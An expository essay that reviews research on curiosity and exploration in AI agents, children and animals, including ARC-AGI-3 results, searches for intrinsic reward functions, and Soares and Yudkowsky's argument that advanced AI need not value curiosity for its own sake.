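Cloos and colleagues tested the effect of the description by running five more agents without it and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This is fairly good evidence that the agents weren't just acting out the word "curious". But five runs could miss a moderate difference, and the comparison counted kinds of activity from a fixed list, which is a poor measure of how playful each one was. These agents still had the memory templates for recording techniques, verified facts and untested hypotheses,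 and an empty file for hypotheses gives an agent some prompting to experiment.

The description wasn't enough either, since five agents using GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6 had the same file and did much less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded making a pattern on the ground. How much an agent does therefore depends heavily on the model or the coding software around it. In the article that *Media Monitor* summarises, Phillip Isola, one of the paper's authors, points out that the system had learned from human culture, and engineers had trained it, before it reached the island. Basketball and memorials are familiar from human writing, so their appearance is weak evidence of a drive to play. The mid-jump throw is better evidence of discovery, because the agents could learn about it only by trying it.

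Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the activities, and Claude Opus 5 scored the playfulness of activities by three Claude models of different sizes. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smallest, Haiku 4.5. Opus 5 was not told which model it was scoring and was instructed to count only physical actions. But it also read the agents' commentary to interpret those actions, so a model that described its blocks more vividly might score higher for the same movements.

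Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was impressed but wanted more evidence of the cognitive functions behind the behaviour, according to UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*. She thinks the models may be playing, but that the paper does not establish it. A version of the bumblebees' second experiment could help. Agents without the description or the automatic message would spend time on two islands, one with movable objects and one with the same objects fixed in place, and then choose where to go. A preference for the island with movable objects would be harder to attribute to a prompt that kept them going, though it would not show that they enjoyed it.

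## Children, adults and agents exploring the same environments

The wild meerkats and the agents on the simulated island lived in places too different to compare how well they explored. Researchers have therefore put children, adults and agents in the same virtual environments, with much the same actions available, so differences in behaviour must come from the explorers rather than their surroundings.

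Even in the same environment, children and agents aren't comparable in every respect. A child who sees a door in a maze already knows what doors are for, while an untrained agent has to find out. But the child has to make sense of a picture, whereas researchers often give agents a list of objects. An experimenter can ask a child to look around, but most agents need a reward instead. Children also play for only minutes, while an agent may practise for millions of steps.

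### Young children in a 3D maze

In *Exploring Exploration*, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020) let 4- and 5-year-olds move through DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment built for training agents. The children used a controller with the same four movements an agent would have. They first explored a maze freely, then searched the same maze for a sweet. The results are preliminary, and the planned sample was 50 children.

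| Group | Share of maze explored freely | Average steps to the sweet |
|---|---|---|
| Low explorers | 22% | 95 |
| Medium explorers | 44% | 89 |
| High explorers | Up to 71% | 66 |

The children may have learned the layout by exploring freely, but those who were good with the controller would also have covered more ground and found the sweet sooner. When the experimenters blocked the direct route, how much the children had explored made no difference.

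The paper reports no results from trained agents. It compares the children with depth-first search, a fixed procedure that follows a path to a dead end and then returns to the most recent junction with an untried branch. At junctions, the children made the same choice as this procedure 90% of the time when they explored freely and 96% of the time when they were looking for the sweet. Kosoy and colleagues expect most reinforcement-learning agents to search less systematically, because a bonus usually draws an agent back to places it has already found by chance. This is a fair description of bonuses based on visit counts, but an agent can compute a bonus based on ensemble disagreement before it enters a new corridor.

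In a second experiment, some children aged 4 to 6 followed a trail of apples to the goal. They explored less of the maze than the other children, but in early data they did no worse when the usual route was later blocked. An agent's designer might expect frequent rewards to leave the agent less prepared for such a change, but nobody tested an agent in these mazes.

### A machine with a hidden rule

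Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, gave 85 children aged 4 and 5 a virtual machine and three objects. Two of the objects could light up the machine. For some children either one was enough on its own, and for others both were needed. Beforehand, about half the children saw demonstrations of both kinds of rule, and the rest saw demonstrations that left the rule unclear.

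On average, children in every group lit the machine within 25 seconds but kept testing it for about three minutes in total. Knowing what kinds of rule were possible made their exploration more informative. Of those who had seen both rules, 71% produced enough evidence to identify the working objects, compared with 32% of the rest.

The researchers compared the children with ideal learners that considered eleven possible rules. Identifying one of eleven equally likely rules takes log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits, and a test with two possible results gives at most 1 bit, so a learner needs at least 3.46 tests on average. The best ideal learner averaged 3.55. The children made about 12 tests, often repeating a combination, and about two-thirds of the children tried the same objects in a different order.

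Repeating a test gives no information if the machine is perfectly reliable, but it does if the machine might behave like lever B. Kosoy and colleagues therefore suggest that children were considering more possibilities than the ideal learners. Their explanation is plausible, but almost any sequence of tests is informative under some set of possibilities. The children may also have enjoyed making the machine light up.

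The experiment shows why an agent should sometimes keep exploring after its first success. An agent rewarded only for lighting the machine would do best to put all three objects on it every time and would never learn which ones mattered.

In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022), Kosoy, Chan and colleagues then gave the task to several learning agents. They made it easier by replacing the picture with symbols, letting an agent place several objects at once and testing the machine automatically after every action. Agents received a reward of 1 for each correct answer in a quiz about the objects and −1 for each wrong one. The agents trained for up to three million steps but did poorly on rules left out of training. None had a curiosity bonus, so we can infer little from their failure about the bonuses in earlier sections.

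The timing of the quiz mattered too. The agents could start it at any time, and agents that acted at random usually started it within a step or two. A program that learned from recordings of this random play earned 0.16 out of 3. When the recordings included at least five steps of exploration before the quiz, it earned 2.06, and with fifteen steps it earned 2.37. But forcing the reinforcement-learning agents to explore for longer made them do worse, so a minimum period of exploration seems to help only a learner that can use what it finds.

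Language models can bring prior knowledge to the task, including adult habits of thought. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which language-model agents reliably worked out rules that required one object but failed on rules that required two. Adults have a similar bias, while young children are more open to two-object rules.

### Twenty minutes in *Crafter*

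*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared people with agents that had intrinsic rewards. The study used *Crafter*, a game resembling *Minecraft* in which players gather materials, make tools and try to stay alive. The analysis covered 26 children, aged 9.4 on average, and 24 adults aged 18 to 25. Participants learned what the buttons did but received no goal or score, and could play for up to 20 minutes.

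One kind of agent received a bonus for moving from familiar situations into new ones, and another for visiting varied states. A third received an extrinsic reward for staying alive and unlocking achievements, such as making a tool. Each trained for a million steps, which would take about 55 hours at the human players' pace.

Adults did better than the agents with intrinsic rewards on every measure of exploration, including achievements and the share of the map they visited, and better than the children on all but one measure. The agents with extrinsic rewards matched adults on average achievements per game, though their reward was for nearly the same thing. Agents needed more than 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar scores.

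Prior knowledge could explain much of this difference. Most of the participants had played *Minecraft* (77% of the children and 54% of the adults), and even a newcomer might guess that wood comes from trees. But experience with the game can't fully explain the age differences, since a larger share of the children had played it. The agents had an advantage in perception because they received labels for the objects around them.

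The researchers also calculated three quantities from each player's behaviour.

| Quantity | What the researchers calculated | Correlation with people's achievement scores |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | How varied the visited states were | Positive |
| Information gain | The average increase in log(1 + N), where N counts uses of an action in a state | Not significant |
| Empowerment | How much actions influenced the next state, added up over all states | Positive |

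The middle measure is closer to novelty than to information gain as defined earlier. It gives 0.69 for the first use of an action and 0.095 for the tenth, regardless of what the player learns from it. Lidayan and colleagues point out that someone could score highly by trying useless actions in every new place. The result is therefore weak evidence that people don't seek information.

The other two correlations are also hard to interpret as motives. Making a tool puts the player in a new state and usually gives them new ways to affect the world, so achievements raise both entropy and empowerment even if the player wants neither. The empowerment measure also treats untried actions as having unpredictable results, so it tends to rise as a player tries more things. The *Little Alchemy 2* study provides better evidence of motives because it analysed individual choices.

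Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for variety early on and for control later. This schedule is worth testing, but the pattern appeared in people and in agents with quite different rewards, so it may just reflect a game in which new states become harder to find.

Children who talked to themselves about goals, with remarks like "I need meat!", unlocked more achievements. The correlation was strong (0.8) but came from only ten children. This result fits the idea that setting goals helps exploration, but a child who understands the game better will also have more goals to mention.

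### When children explore more than adults

Adults explored *Crafter* more effectively, but children sometimes explore more than adults when exploring can lose them rewards. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) showed children and adults 16 blocks, which were striped or spotted and black or white. Three of the four types activated a machine and earned a star (a sticker for children), while the fourth lost the player two. Players could put each block on the machine or put it away. Putting it away carried no penalty but didn't reveal what the block did.

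This creates a *learning trap*. Someone who loses stars on a white striped block may conclude that all striped blocks are bad, and then never find out that black striped ones are good. Only 10% of the 42 adults in the first study learned the full rule, compared with 70% of the 64 children aged 4 to 7 in the second.

The second figure is too high because it excludes 31 children whose answers contradicted what they had seen. The correct rule fit everything they had seen, so none of them can have given it. Including them lowers the figure to about 47%, still well above the adults'. A third study used the same procedure and exclusions for both ages and again found that children explored and learned more. Both groups expected blocks resembling a bad one to be bad too, but children were more willing to try them. In a fourth study, adults who saw the evidence that children typically gathered learned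 as children did, and vice versa.

Learning more didn't make the children richer. They finished the second study with 9.4 stickers on average, compared with 9.6 stars for adults in the first. Whether another test is worthwhile depends on how long the game will last. If a player thinks a type of block is bad with probability p, and would see it n more times after testing it, the test pays only if

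$$(1-p)(1+n) > 2p$$

At p = 0.8, n must be more than 7. Each type appeared only four times, so an adult who believed p was 0.8 was right to avoid that type. An agent with a long time left should accept more early losses than one about to finish, and should be slow to rule out a whole category after one bad result.

Mistakes may also do less harm to the young. Gopnik's *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* describes young rats that approach a cue for an electric shock rather than an uninformative cue, especially when their mother is present. A protective parent makes early exploration safer, much as a mentor does for Cohen and colleagues' agent.

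### Does exploration cool with age?

*Searching for Rewards Like a Child Means Less Generalization* (Schulz, Wu and colleagues, 2019) compared how, and how much, 55 children aged 7 and 8, 55 children aged 9 to 11, and 50 adults explored. Participants had 25 clicks on each of ten grids, in which tiles with similar rewards were close together, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Children’s Preference for Learning Could Help Create Curious AI*. Children tried more tiles than adults but earned less. They generalised less from one tile to its neighbours and were more attracted to uncertain tiles, but their choices weren't reliably more random.

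Giron, Ciranka and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization*, extended this to 281 people aged 5 to 55, including some from the earlier study. In their model, the value of a tile is

$$q = m + \beta\sqrt{v}$$

where m is its expected reward, v is the uncertainty about it and β is how much the person values uncertainty. Suppose one tile has an expected reward of 0.5 and an uncertainty √v of 0.1, while another has 0.4 and 0.3. A person with β = 0.2 prefers the first, and one with β = 1 prefers the second. A separate parameter sets how often people depart at random from the highest value.

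Randomness fell until about age 8 and β until about 9, while generalisation increased until about 13. Each then levelled off. The early fall in randomness may explain why Schulz and colleagues, whose youngest participants were 7, found no reliable difference in randomness.

Psychologists often compare development with *simulated annealing*, an optimisation method named after the slow cooling of metal. The program makes random changes to a solution and sometimes accepts a worse one. In the standard version, the probability of accepting it is e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the loss and T is the "temperature". A loss of 1 is accepted 37% of the time at T = 1 but less than 1% of the time at T = 0.2. Giron and colleagues used this and a related method to search for good settings of the three parameters, starting from those of 5- and 6-year-olds. The best-performing method followed a path similar to human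 development until adolescence. Adults had less generalisation and a lower β than the program, but earned about as much.

Many agents already have a cooling schedule that makes their actions less random during training. The trained agents in *Crafter* began with entirely random actions and reduced these to 1% over 250,000 steps. Giron and colleagues' results suggest also adjusting the bonus for uncertainty and the breadth of generalisation. But an agent's schedule usually covers one task, while childhood prepares a person for many, so copying the human curve within one game would be a mistake if the lesson from human development is about learning how to explore across games. Giron and colleagues tested different people at each age, so they did not observe anyone's strategy changing.

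Exploration does not narrow with age in every setting. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* cites findings that older children explore physical objects more broadly than younger ones, who tend to repeat themselves.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games whose rules and goals players must discover by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reports that people solved every environment. *Schema* (2026) reports that the 25 public games have 183 levels and that the foundation withholds 110 others for testing and competition.

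The score depends on how many actions a player needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares this number, a, with a baseline h from people playing for the first time. For each completed level, the score is

$$\min\big(1.15,\ (h/a)^2\big)$$

A player who needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. According to *VISTA* (2026), unfinished levels score zero and later levels count for more.

The table shows how quickly the scores rose in 2026. The first score is from a revision of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, and the others are from the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The last column converts each score into a number of actions, assuming the model finished every level with equal efficiency.

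| Model | Date | Score | Actions relative to the human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | 14 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | 1.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September | 62.7% | 1.3 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's context features | September | 99.9% | Equal |

These conversions are only a guide, since unfinished levels can also lower a score. The two results for GPT-6 Astra come from the same day but used different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. The higher-scoring run used features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context. Keeping better track of past discoveries can evidently improve a score without any change in the model's curiosity.

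Performance also depends on perception. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games. On these, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed an average of 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, although a preview version of the model had scored only 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. The comparison is rough, and text may handicap people just as grids handicap a language model. But it suggests that some of the models' early failures were due to poor perception rather than poor exploration.

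A high score shows that a model can gather the information it needs without instructions, which is an advance on agents that needed a million steps in *Crafter*. But it doesn't measure whether the model seeks information for its own sake. Every action counts against the player, so the scoring discourages testing an object that has no bearing on the goal. Under the same formula, the children at the light-up machine would score about 9%, because they made 12 tests and an ideal learner would make 3.55. To measure curiosity, the games would have to let players stay in a level they had already solved, without lowering their score, and record whether they kept investigating.

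## How evolution or a designer would choose a reward for exploring

Most of the bonuses described so far began as a researcher's idea of what an explorer should value, such as rarity or surprise. A designer could instead decide how to score an agent's whole life, then search for the reward that leads to the highest score. Natural selection resembles such a search, since it favours animals that leave more descendants, whatever those animals want.

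The comparison assumes that animals are born with an interest in exploring. The psychologist Clark Hull traced all motivation to bodily needs such as hunger and to things animals had learned to associate with them, so a rat might explore only because exploring had led to food. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this explanation. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned much of an association. A learned signal for food also loses its appeal if the food stops coming, whereas the chance to explore stays attractive.

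### Scoring whole lifetimes

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the search into a mathematical question, the *optimal reward problem*. The best reward function for an agent is

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\,E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

- *A* is the agent, including its senses, memory and learning rule.
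- *r_A* is a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a reward at every step, and 𝓡_A is the set of such rules in the search.
- *E* is an environment, drawn at random from a distribution *P*.
- *h* is the history of one lifetime, in which the agent learns in *E* from the rewards of *r_A*.
- *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that lifetime, such as how much the agent ate.

The two expectations average over environments and over chance events within a life, and "arg max" selects the reward function with the highest average *F*. The agent learns from *r_A*, not from *F*, and the search changes *r_A* only between lifetimes. The reward can therefore encode facts that hold in every environment, such as that food is good, but each agent has to learn where the food is in its own environment.

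The set 𝓡_A includes rewards that match the agent's gains in fitness as they occur. The best reward in the set can't do worse than these by definition, so it means little that some other reward is best. Which reward is best, and by how much, is more informative.

In the first experiment, food was in one corner of a 6 × 6 grid and water in another. Fitness depended only on eating, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave the agent −0.01 when it was only hungry and −0.05 when it was also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. But if the penalty was too large, the agent avoided thirst at the expense of eating.

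The second experiment produced something closer to curiosity. Two boxes contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step, and a closed box always had food in it again. In a second version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. These are the best of 54,000 reward functions for each version:

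| Agent's situation | Food throughout life | Food only in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, has just opened a box | 0.1 or 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, anything else | −0.01 to −0.05 | −0.05 |

Both reward functions gave a hungry agent more reward for opening a box than for anything else except eating. In the second version, the agent spent its early life opening empty boxes, so it was ready when the food arrived. An agent with a fitness-based reward still had to learn that boxes contained food.

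Singh and colleagues describe this behaviour as play and exploration, but opening a box earned the same reward the thousandth time as the first, so the reward was not a novelty bonus. A fixed reward for opening boxes was enough because every environment had boxes that worked the same way.

They conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only in degree. Sex is more closely tied to having descendants than childhood play is, but both merely predict reproductive success. (Whether something that evolved as a means becomes an end for the animal is a separate question.)

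### A bird that can't remember where it looked

In a later experiment, the food kept moving. A simulated bird searched for a worm at the ends of three short corridors, and each time it ate one, another appeared in one of the other two. The bird couldn't see the worm from a distance or remember which corridors it had checked. Singh and colleagues searched over rewards of the form

$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\Big(1 - \frac{1}{c}\Big)$$

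where φ_F is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for neglected actions. An action the bird had last taken 100 steps ago therefore earned a bonus of 0.98, compared with 0.49 for one it had taken two steps ago.

| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
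| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating and neglected actions | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did worse than chance because it usually got stuck. Its model of the world predicted food wherever it had found food before, and it had no reason to look elsewhere. A bonus of β/√N would eventually fade and leave the bird stuck again. This bonus recovers with time, which suits a world where the bird always has to keep searching.

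The researchers had included the term for neglected actions because they expected it to make the bird search systematically. The search over rewards chose only the relative weights of two terms, so the result shows that this kind of curiosity helps the bird, but not that an unguided process would discover it.

### Why a limited agent needs a different reward

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute these gains to the agent's limitations. To test this, they let the bird see the worm but varied how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that planned no steps ahead acted at random whatever its reward. One that planned at least eight steps ahead could always find a route to the worm, and no bonus improved on rewarding only eating. Between these extremes, the bonus for neglected actions helped, sometimes as much as planning two steps further.

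The bonus also partly made up for the bird's missing memory. When the bird couldn't see the worm, even unlimited planning was not enough, because the bird was planning with a faulty model. In a longer test, the bonus let the bird eat about two-thirds as many worms as a planner that kept track of where it had looked.

Another limitation made it better for the bird to avoid part of the world. One grid had a dark passage where the bird couldn't tell two squares apart, so its model kept making mistakes there. The best reward gave a small positive weight to rarely tried actions (0.047) and a large negative weight to places where the model stayed wrong (−0.963). With this reward, the bird took the long way round and ate more than six times as many worms as it did when rewarded only for eating.

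This penalty differs from a surprise bonus with a minus sign because it uses a running average in which overestimates and underestimates of a probability cancel out. Lever B would therefore incur almost no penalty once the learner knew its odds. The bird avoided what it couldn't model, which didn't include everything random.

A short life is also a limitation. Singh and colleagues point out that the agent with the boxes could have learned the best policy from a simple reward for eating, given enough time in an unchanging world. But the agent's fitness is measured over its whole lifetime, including the time it spends learning.

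Designers often add *shaping* rewards, which speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Shaping rewards could not have helped the forgetful bird, because getting stuck was the best policy under its own model. The bird needed a reward that permanently changed what it tried to do.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limitations would gain nothing from a separate reward. If it can already find and follow the policy with the highest fitness, no other reward can lead it to a better one. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, similarly argue that if an animal fully understood the world, it would do best to value only its number of descendants.

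### Two boxes and a limited number of openings

A small calculation shows how a bonus can replace planning. Suppose box A always contains half a portion of food, and the agent has opened it often enough to know this. Box B contains either a full portion every time or nothing every time, and the agent correctly puts the chance of a full portion at 40%. Both boxes refill after each opening, and the agent can open a box n times in its life.

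A one-step planner compares 0.5 with 0.4 and always opens A. A full planner also considers what it could do with the information. Opening B first costs 0.1 portions on average. But there is a 40% chance of discovering an extra half portion for each of the remaining n − 1 openings, so the net gain is

$$0.4 \times 0.5 \times (n-1) - 0.1$$

This is positive whenever n is at least 2. For ten openings, the information is worth 1.8 portions. The table shows what happens if each agent also receives a bonus of 0.2 for opening a box for the first time. The bonus affects the agent's choices but is not food.

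| Agent | Average food, one opening | Average food, ten openings |
|---|---|---|
| One-step planner, no bonus | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| One-step planner with bonus | 0.4 | 6.7 |
| Full planner, no bonus | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Full planner with bonus | 0.4 | 6.7 |

If half of all lives have one opening and half have ten, the bonus raises the one-step planner's average from 2.75 portions to 3.55. The full planner averages 3.6 without the bonus. A search over reward functions would therefore select the bonus for the one-step planner but not for the full planner.

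The full planner also needs the right beliefs. If it put the chance of a full portion in B at 2%, the information would seem worth only 0.09 portions over ten openings, less than the 0.48 it would expect to give up by opening B. It would therefore never open B or learn that its estimate was wrong. A first-opening bonus above 0.39 would make it open B, so curiosity can compensate for bad beliefs as well as for poor planning.

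### Rewards that a program learned

Testing every candidate reward soon becomes impractical, so researchers looked for faster methods. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) used an evolutionary algorithm, which varies programs and keeps the more successful ones, in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*. Barto (2010) describes a method that starts with a random reward function and gradually adjusts it to raise fitness. This method found good rewards for both the hunger-and-thirst task and the boxes.

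Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, relied less on hand-picked terms. Their reward function is a neural network that receives the history of the agent's whole life so far. The program trains it in four steps:

1. A new agent with a random policy starts life in a randomly drawn task.
2. The agent learns only from the network's rewards.
3. The program estimates how changes to the network would have altered the agent's learning, and therefore the extrinsic reward it collected over its life.
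4. The program adjusts the network and repeats the process.

One task had an invisible goal that stayed in the same place throughout an agent's life of 200 episodes. Until agents found the goal, the learned reward drew them to places they hadn't visited, and then it stopped. A count bonus and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module kept drawing agents away from the goal after they had found it. The reward network could learn to stop because no life in its training contained a second goal.

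Another task had three objects whose values changed from one life to the next. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. An agent that always went to C would earn 0.25 per visit on average. An agent that tried A and C once each and then kept to the better of the two would earn about 0.40 per visit from then on. The learned reward produced the second strategy and discouraged visits to B throughout.

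B's value is as uncertain as C's, but B can never be better than C, so the agent gains nothing by learning B's value. A novelty or information-gain bonus would have encouraged the agent to try B as well. The learned reward favoured only information that could improve the agent's later choices, much as the full planner does with the boxes.

When A and C swapped values every 250 episodes, the learned reward began to penalise the agent's current choice a few episodes before each swap. The agent then behaved more randomly and adapted faster after the swap.

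Zheng and colleagues also compared passing on a reward with passing on behaviour. Passing on a trained policy worked better when nothing else changed, because the agents didn't have to learn from scratch. But when the researchers reversed the effects of the movement actions, the policy did poorly, while the learned reward still worked. By analogy, inborn motives may be more useful than fixed behaviour to animals whose bodies change as they grow, although an experiment in small grids is weak evidence for this.

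In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched for whole programs that compute a bonus. They generated about 52,000 programs with at most seven operations and tested half of them, scoring each by how many different squares an agent using it visited in a grid. The highest-scoring program, FAST, trains a network to predict the agent's last action from the state that followed. The bonus is large when the prediction changes sharply from one state to the next, as it might when the agent leaves a corridor where it usually goes forward and enters a corner where it usually turns.

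Of the 16 best programs, 13 were versions of FAST, which measures neither novelty nor learning progress. The 16 did better than three published bonuses, including random network distillation, in the grid and on Acrobot, and about as well in three other simulated control tasks. But the score in the grid was a measure of exploration, so the search was bound to favour programs that made agents explore. The search provides evidence about which bonuses work, and much less about whether selection for finding food or producing offspring would lead to curiosity.

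Alet and colleagues also searched 2,500 ways of combining the bonus i with the extrinsic reward r, this time scoring agents by their extrinsic reward in a game about landing a spacecraft. The winner was

$$\hat r_t = \frac{(1+i_t-t/T)\,i_t+(t/T)\,r_t}{1+i_t}$$

where t/T is the fraction of its life the agent has completed. With a bonus of 0.1 and an extrinsic reward of 1, the bonus contributes 0.1 at the start and 0.009 at the end, while the extrinsic reward's contribution rises from 0 to 0.91. This resembles the decline in people's attraction to uncertainty during childhood, but the schedule came from a single game.

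None of these searches produced a reward for learning progress, but none was well suited to finding one. Singh, Sorg and their colleagues didn't include such a term among their candidates, and Alet and colleagues' programming language couldn't express it. The agents that Zheng and colleagues trained didn't predict their surroundings, so they had no prediction errors whose decline could be rewarded.

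### From small grids to ancestors

The results depend heavily on the worlds the researchers built. For example, Singh and colleagues set the boxes' 10% chance of closing so that running between the two would usually get the agent more food than waiting at one. They measured fitness only by food, so exploring took time but never killed the agent. In a world with predators, the best reward might produce as much fear as curiosity.

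Evolution can change the agent as well as its reward. In the two-box example, a planner that looked two openings ahead would open B without a bonus. Natural selection might therefore have produced better planning instead of curiosity, depending on which was easier to evolve and less of a burden on the animal. The simulations do not measure either burden.

Singh and colleagues think exploration and play probably became rewarding because they helped animals reproduce. The simulations make this plausible, but they provide no evidence about the animals' ancestors. Researchers could get more direct evidence by studying a wild population in which curiosity is partly inherited and counting the offspring that more and less curious animals leave when food is easy or hard to find. The comparison of neophobia in 136 bird species is a step in this direction, but it did not measure curiosity or count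 offspring.

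## Curiosity as an end or a means, and what follows for AI goals

Even if curiosity evolved because it helped animals reproduce, a curious animal could want knowledge either as an *instrumental* goal, because it serves something else the animal wants, or as a *terminal* goal, for its own sake. A woman who learns Portuguese only to get a job in Lisbon will probably stop if the job falls through, while one who learns it because she loves the language will carry on.

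In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, separates three things that people call curiosity. The first is a set of behaviours that help a mind understand the world, the second is the evolved drive that produces those behaviours in people, and the third is the enjoyment of finding things out, which people value for its own sake. An AI may need the behaviours to get anything done, but that doesn't mean it will have the drive or value the enjoyment.

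A commenter on the post draws a similar distinction about the fear of death. That fear presumably evolved because dead animals have no more offspring. But the commenter wouldn't be content to die after having a million children, because the evolutionary explanation doesn't change what they want.

### Two readings of an animal's curiosity

The case for the instrumental reading has four steps:

1. An animal that wants information only for its uses should lose interest in information that it knows to be useless.
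2. Animals and people often do lose interest. The capuchins stopped testing objects when this brought no food, and people were most curious about the trivia questions they expected to need.
3. When interest persists, as in the macaques that gave up fluid for counterfactual information, the animal may not know that the information is useless.
4. There is therefore no need to suppose that animals want information for its own sake.

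The case for the terminal reading starts from the opposite prediction:

1. Someone who wants information for its own sake should stay interested even when they know it is useless.
2. Readers of a detective novel know that the murderer's name won't help them with anything, and they still want to know it.
3. They don't regard this as a mistake. Most people are glad to be curious, and see knowledge as worth having for itself.
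4. Information is therefore at least partly an end for people.

It is hard to deny that people sometimes want information as an end in itself. Every goal except pleasure could be recast as a means to pleasure, so the objection that curious people really want the pleasure of finding out isn't specific to curiosity.

It is harder to determine whether animals seek information for its own sake, because nobody can tell a monkey that the information is useless. An experimenter could let macaques discover this over thousands of trials in which knowing the counterfactual outcome never helped. If they kept giving up fluid to see that outcome, it would be much less plausible that they wanted the information for its usefulness.

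In reinforcement learning, the designer adds the bonus as a means, but the learning rule treats it as an end. Training on the bonus does not determine which goal the agent pursues afterwards, because a reward strengthens whatever behaviour earned it, and several different goals could have produced that behaviour.

### Calculating what information is worth

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky develop the argument about AI in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It runs roughly as follows:

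1. An agent that wants to achieve difficult things has to learn about the world, including things whose use isn't obvious.
2. People do this partly through an emotion. They feel curious, and enjoy finding the answer.
3. An agent could get the same benefit by estimating how useful a piece of information is likely to be, which decision theorists call the *value of information*.
4. An agent that already did this would have no reason to start wanting discoveries for their own sake, because that would take resources away from its other goals.
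5. An agent that began with a drive might replace it with the more efficient calculation.

Soares and Yudkowsky argue that an agent could learn how often odd patches of ground hide something useful. They are answering the obvious objection to the third step, that no calculation would tell an agent to dig up an odd patch that happens to hide treasure. Suppose the agent has dug up thousands of odd patches, and one in 200 hid something that saved it 1,000 minutes of work. What it finds then saves it an average of five minutes per patch, so it should dig whenever digging takes less than that, even if it has no idea what is there.

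An animal with a fixed urge that made it willing to dig for up to five minutes per patch would behave the same way as the calculating agent. Their behavior would differ only if the odds changed. If treasure turned up in one patch in 2,000, an average patch would be worth half a minute of digging. The calculating agent would give up on most patches once it noticed the change, while the animal would keep digging.

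For the fourth step, Soares and Yudkowsky imagine a drug that makes people feel delighted whenever they open a car door. People open car doors to get to the shops. The drug wouldn't make them better at shopping, and it might make them worse if they stood opening and closing the door. In their view, an AI that sought information only for its uses would regard a curiosity pill much as people would regard that drug.

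They treat boredom similarly. Imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It might use up one galaxy trying different recipes, until further improvements were too small to matter, and then make the best one forever. A person would find this unbearably dull, but the AI would not be making a mistake by its own standards.

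The first three steps support the conclusion that an advanced AI need not be curious, and the last two are meant to show that it probably won't be. Soares and Yudkowsky call a purely instrumental calculation the most likely outcome, but not guaranteed.

### Limited agents and leftover drives

Calculating the value of information exactly is less attractive for real agents, which have limited time and data. The calculation would have to cover every possible answer and everything the agent could do with each one. The five-minute rule for digging avoids that work, but an agent that has never dug anywhere doesn't have the figures the rule needs. In the example of the two boxes, a bonus could make up for both short-sighted planning and a mistaken first estimate.

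Soares and Yudkowsky could reply that a capable agent would borrow figures from similar cases and correct them much faster than evolution can. They also doubt that human curiosity is a good guide, since students are often bored by the mathematics of lightning, which is far more useful than stories about Thor. The objection is still a good reason to give a limited agent a bias towards exploring. It doesn't show that the agent has to *value* exploring, because it can follow a rule of thumb and drop it when it finds a better one.

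The more serious difficulty is how an AI becomes capable. One commenter on Soares's post expects powerful AIs to have curiosity drives by default. A superintelligence could plan its own exploration, but it must first develop from a less capable system, and a curiosity drive is an effective way to keep such a system improving.

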